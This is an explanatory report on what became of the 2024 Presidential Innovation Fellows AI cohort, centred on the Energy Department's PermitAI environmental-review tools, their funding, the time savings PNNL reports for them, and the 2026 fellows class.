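Eighty former 18F employees appealed on May 28 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints about dismissals. They argued that the administration had not followed the rules for layoffs (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE, former staff claim*). Their case does not directly affect the eleven fellows, who belonged to a different TTS office.

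### Fellows who stayed

At least three of the eleven were still fellows after February 2025. Versaggi was at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in April, Raparla was at Energy in August, and Pavur, by his own account, stayed at State until September. So at most eight members of the cohort left for good in the February dismissals, and the number may be much lower.

No known public source shows whether GSA dismissed any of those eight, or whether they resigned or served out their terms.

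Little is publicly known about where the fellows work now. Versaggi's biography on the Presidential Innovation Fellows website describes him as a consultant on AI business strategy, but it is undated and doesn't mention CMS, so he may well have written it before he started there.

### Versaggi's work at CMS

Versaggi had a two-year term and was assigned to spread AI throughout CMS's operations, according to Alfred University's *Alumnus Matthew Versaggi ’87 talks AI at engineering seminar* (2025). His term would have run until about June 2026. The article describes a talk he gave at the university on April 17, 2025, in which he discussed uses of AI across health care, such as detecting fraud and predicting when patients are near the end of life. It does not cover what he had done at CMS.

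The agency did adopt AI widely during and around his term. It opened an internal chatbot to employees through a waitlist and later to the whole agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CMS built a waitlist for its AI chatbot* (2026). Andres Colón Pérez, the agency's chief technology architect, described the rollout. In September 2025, CMS (2025) published a new version of its AI playbook, edited by two other people, with changes meant to help staff apply it directly. An official has since said that 80% of the workforce uses AI in daily operations, according to GovCIO Media's *‘One CMS’ Strategy Aims to Modernize Operations, Combat Fraud*.

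No known source credits Versaggi with any of this. He could have contributed by training staff, since he had earlier founded an in-house "College of Artificial Intelligence" that taught hundreds of technologists. But CMS had issued the first version of its AI playbook in 2021, before he arrived, and it might have adopted the chatbot just as quickly without him.

### PermitAI and its document database

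PermitAI is the best-documented project linked to a member of the cohort. Raparla discussed it in August 2025 in Nextgov/FCW's *How a national lab is using data and AI*. He was then a fellow with the Department of Energy's Office of Policy and its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. He called PermitAI a "flagship" for the department and said the aim was to build faster.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the Department of Energy's research laboratories, builds PermitAI for the Office of Policy to make old environmental reviews easier to reuse. The department's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025) explains that federal agencies have produced hundreds of thousands of documents over 50 years under NEPA, the environmental review law, and that they often wrote a document for one project and then filed it away. PNNL's *Faster, More Informed Environmental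 Permitting with AI-Guided Support* (2024) reports that reviewers told the project's leader, the data scientist Sameera Horawalavithana, that without access to earlier reviews they felt they were starting from scratch each time. It also gives Horawalavithana's estimate that an environmental impact statement, the most thorough type of review, costs $100,000 to $1 million and takes two to four years.

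A researcher planning a power line through a desert, for example, might want every earlier study of how construction affects tortoises there. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps all impact statements, but in 2024 there was no central collection of the two shorter document types: environmental assessments, which examine whether a project's effects are significant, and categorical exclusions, which cover routine actions that normally have no significant effect. Even the Energy Department could not download all of its own from one place, an official told Government Executive in August 2024 (*Energy Department wants to use AI to speed up permitting*).

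PNNL released the first version of its database, the NEPA Text Corpus (NEPATEC), in June 2024. It held about 28,000 documents and 4.6 million pages, all from impact statements that the EPA had already gathered. Raparla cannot have contributed much to it, because the cohort started that month and the Office of Policy had begun the project with PNNL in 2023.

The second version followed in August 2025, with about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Ushers in a New Era for Faster, Better Federal Permitting* (2025). The Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the Army Corps of Engineers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had given PNNL access to their files. PNNL used AI to sort the documents and label them with details such as the type of review, following a data standard from the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

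The second version has about twenty times as many projects as the first but only about four times as many documents, so the average fell from roughly ten documents per review to two per project. Most of the added projects therefore probably had short, routine reviews, which are useful to an official handling a similar project but contain less analysis to reuse in a major one.

PNNL has since raised its count to over 140,000 documents without announcing a new version of NEPATEC, though the Department of Energy had planned one for the end of 2025. PNNL may have added documents or counted them differently. Its *PermitAI Resources and Publications* lists an early version of a separate dataset, the Permitting Text Corpus, released in April 2026. The corpus is part of a planned expansion from NEPA reviews to federal, state and local permits.

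Raparla was on the project during the second version's development, but no known source describes his tasks. As a product manager at the department's headquarters, he may have helped bring in other agencies or decide which tools to build. More than 100 PNNL staff have worked on PermitAI, so his share of the technical work was probably small.

### Funding

Biden's AI order had directed the Department of Energy to develop AI models for permitting and environmental reviews. By April 2024, the department had announced the VoltAIc Initiative with $13 million, and PNNL received $300,000 for a pilot of what became PermitAI. In August, Government Executive reported that spending on AI permitting tools was nearly $20 million. Most of the increase from $13 million probably came from the $6.1 million provided by the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large infrastructure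 projects.

In December 2024, PNNL reported another $10 million for PermitAI, to be used over two years. This may have been PNNL's share of the nearly $20 million, so adding the two amounts could count the same money twice.

### Tools and time savings

PNNL launched SearchNEPA, its first tool, in late 2024. Users can filter documents by place, project or type of review, and an AI assistant called ChatNEPA answers questions about them. CommentNEPA extracts the separate points in public comments, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by topic. Users can move a comment to another category or have the AI rewrite a summary. WriteNEPA drafts sections for experts to check.

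PNNL reported time savings for all three tasks in a set of 2026 slides, PNNL's *PermitAI*.

| Task | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Searching old reviews | "Around 50% efficiency gains" | Feedback from testing by more than 700 users, with no method given |
| Sorting public comments | 94% of the time on average | More than ten real sets of comments from four agencies |
| Drafting sections | Up to about 15% of the time | 19 experts assessed AI coding agents on sample tasks |

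The search figure is the weakest. PNNL did not describe a timed comparison, and a 50% gain in efficiency could mean that a search takes half as long or that users get 50% more done in the same time. The figure also applies only to research. If an expert spent a fifth of a review looking up old documents, halving that work would save a tenth of the expert's time.

The 94% figure for comment sorting is better supported because CommentNEPA worked on real comments, including some sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Bureau of Land Management. PNNL found that the tool classified them "generally similarly" to experts but gave no error rate in the slides, so it is unclear how often the tool missed a serious objection. The figure covers only the work before officials start answering the comments.

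The drafting figure comes from DraftNEPABench, a test that PNNL developed with OpenAI and described in *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Nineteen experts in fields such as biology, geology and law prepared 102 tasks from published impact statements. The AI agents had to find facts in several reference documents and write a subsection following detailed instructions. The experts found that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection.

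The test covered coding agents in general, not WriteNEPA as officials would use it. PNNL wrote that the agents had the "potential" to save this time, so the experts may have estimated the saving without timing themselves. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had an interest in a good result. But the agents dated from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones could well save more.

None of these figures shows that an agency has approved a project sooner. A review also includes field studies, public comment periods and negotiations between agencies, which better search and drafting tools would shorten only slightly. PermitAI could still be worth its cost if it saved many experts a few hours a week or helped them find evidence they would have missed.

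### Testing and status in 2026

About 30 people at Energy were testing SearchNEPA in December 2024. By August 2025 there were more than 200 federal testers, and by 2026 PNNL counted 750 across PermitAI. The growth shows that agencies were interested, but the counts don't measure how many testers used the tools regularly.

PNNL has also added tools for checking legal citations, finding court decisions and preparing categorical exclusions. PNNL says its applications are available only for testing by federal users, except for NEPA-MCP, which is open source. NEPA-MCP lets AI agents look up federal data on matters such as wetlands and endangered species around a site.

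It is not yet settled who will run the project in the long term. Energy had hoped to finish the research and development in 2026, and PNNL was looking for commercial partners or more funding to develop the technology further. PNNL's project page, *PermitAI*, presents the tools as services that agencies can build into their own systems, which would let them use the tools without adopting a new website.

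### Why PermitAI outlived the change of administration

The project's stated aim changed with the administration. In August 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) wanted faster permits for clean energy to address the climate crisis. Officials were considering a tool to list state and local rules for electric vehicle chargers. A year later, the department promoted PermitAI as a way to "unleash American energy", and the White House wanted faster permits for oil, gas and data centers. PNNL's planned expansion now includes geothermal energy and critical minerals.

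The technology needed little change because NEPA applies to pipelines as well as wind farms, and reviewers of either may need old studies of the same river or endangered species. Trump had revoked the order that first called for PermitAI, but his later policies gave it new backing. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to modernize their permitting technology, and in July his AI Action Plan supported testing PermitAI across agencies.

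PNNL was already using "PermitAI" in place of "PolicyAI" on December 3, 2024, while Biden was still president, so the new name was not a response to the change of administration.

Raparla's project had support from both administrations, which probably gave Raparla a stronger case for staying than a fellow working on a policy that Trump had reversed. That support did not guarantee the position, however, since GSA's supervisors reportedly had no say in the February dismissals.

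### The 2026 class

GSA does not appear to have announced a class of fellows in 2025, although the Presidential Innovation Fellows website says the program hires every year. GSA announced the next known class on April 23, 2026, 22 months after it announced the AI cohort. The class had 17 fellows with one-year terms at ten agencies.

Two of the three example projects in GSA's announcement of the new class involved AI, though the class was not limited to it. One was to build AI tools that speed up infrastructure permits. The other was to prepare staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs to use AI and to carry out AI projects that improve veterans' care. The third project concerned the reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

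FedScoop published each fellow's name and office, which GSA had not done for the 2024 AI cohort. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Energy and State each received three fellows, and NIST received two. CMS received one, in its office for consumer information and insurance oversight. No fellows went to FHFA, the EEOC or the Justice Department, which had received the most in 2024.

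Several of the placements may involve permitting. Jessica Wang joined the Energy Department's Office of Policy, which sponsors PermitAI and where Raparla had worked. Mahruq Siddiqui went to the Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the data standard for the database. Daniel Elkins joined the Army Corps of Engineers' Regulatory Program, which issues permits for construction in rivers and wetlands. Anne Marie Alexander went to the Coast Guard office that approves bridges. GSA did not say which fellows were assigned to its example projects, so any of the four could have a different assignment.
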